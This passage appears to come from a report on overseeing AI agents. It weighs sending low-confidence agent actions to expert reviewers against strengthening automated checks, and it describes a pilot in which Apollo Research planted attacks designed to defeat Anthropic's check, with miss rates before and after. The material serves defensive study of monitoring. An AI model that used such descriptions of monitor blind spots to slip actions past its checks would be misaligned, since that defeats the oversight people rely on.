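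Choosing which cases people review is the difficult part. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends stronger controls where the stakes are high, the action is hard to reverse or the agent has wide powers. A company could also send people the actions its check classified with the lowest confidence. Suppose half of the 116 missed commands were among those, and experts caught 70% of them. That would stop about 41 more commands and raise the total share stopped from 89.0% to 92.9%. The other 58 would still get through because no expert would see them.

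Showing reviewers only selected cases may not help if they lack expertise. The ordinary users in Yan's study did no better when an automated reviewer passed them only doubtful actions. No study has yet compared experts reviewing selected cases with an automated check on the same faults.

Specialists can also improve the check itself. In a two-week pilot that Anthropic describes, Apollo Research planted artificial attacks in real coding runs, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen the check. The check's miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the Apollo attacks that Anthropic never saw, the stronger check caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The pilot removed roughly 40% of the check's misses, while the testers' approvals would have removed about 5%, though the two results aren't directly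 comparable because Apollo designed its attacks to defeat the check.
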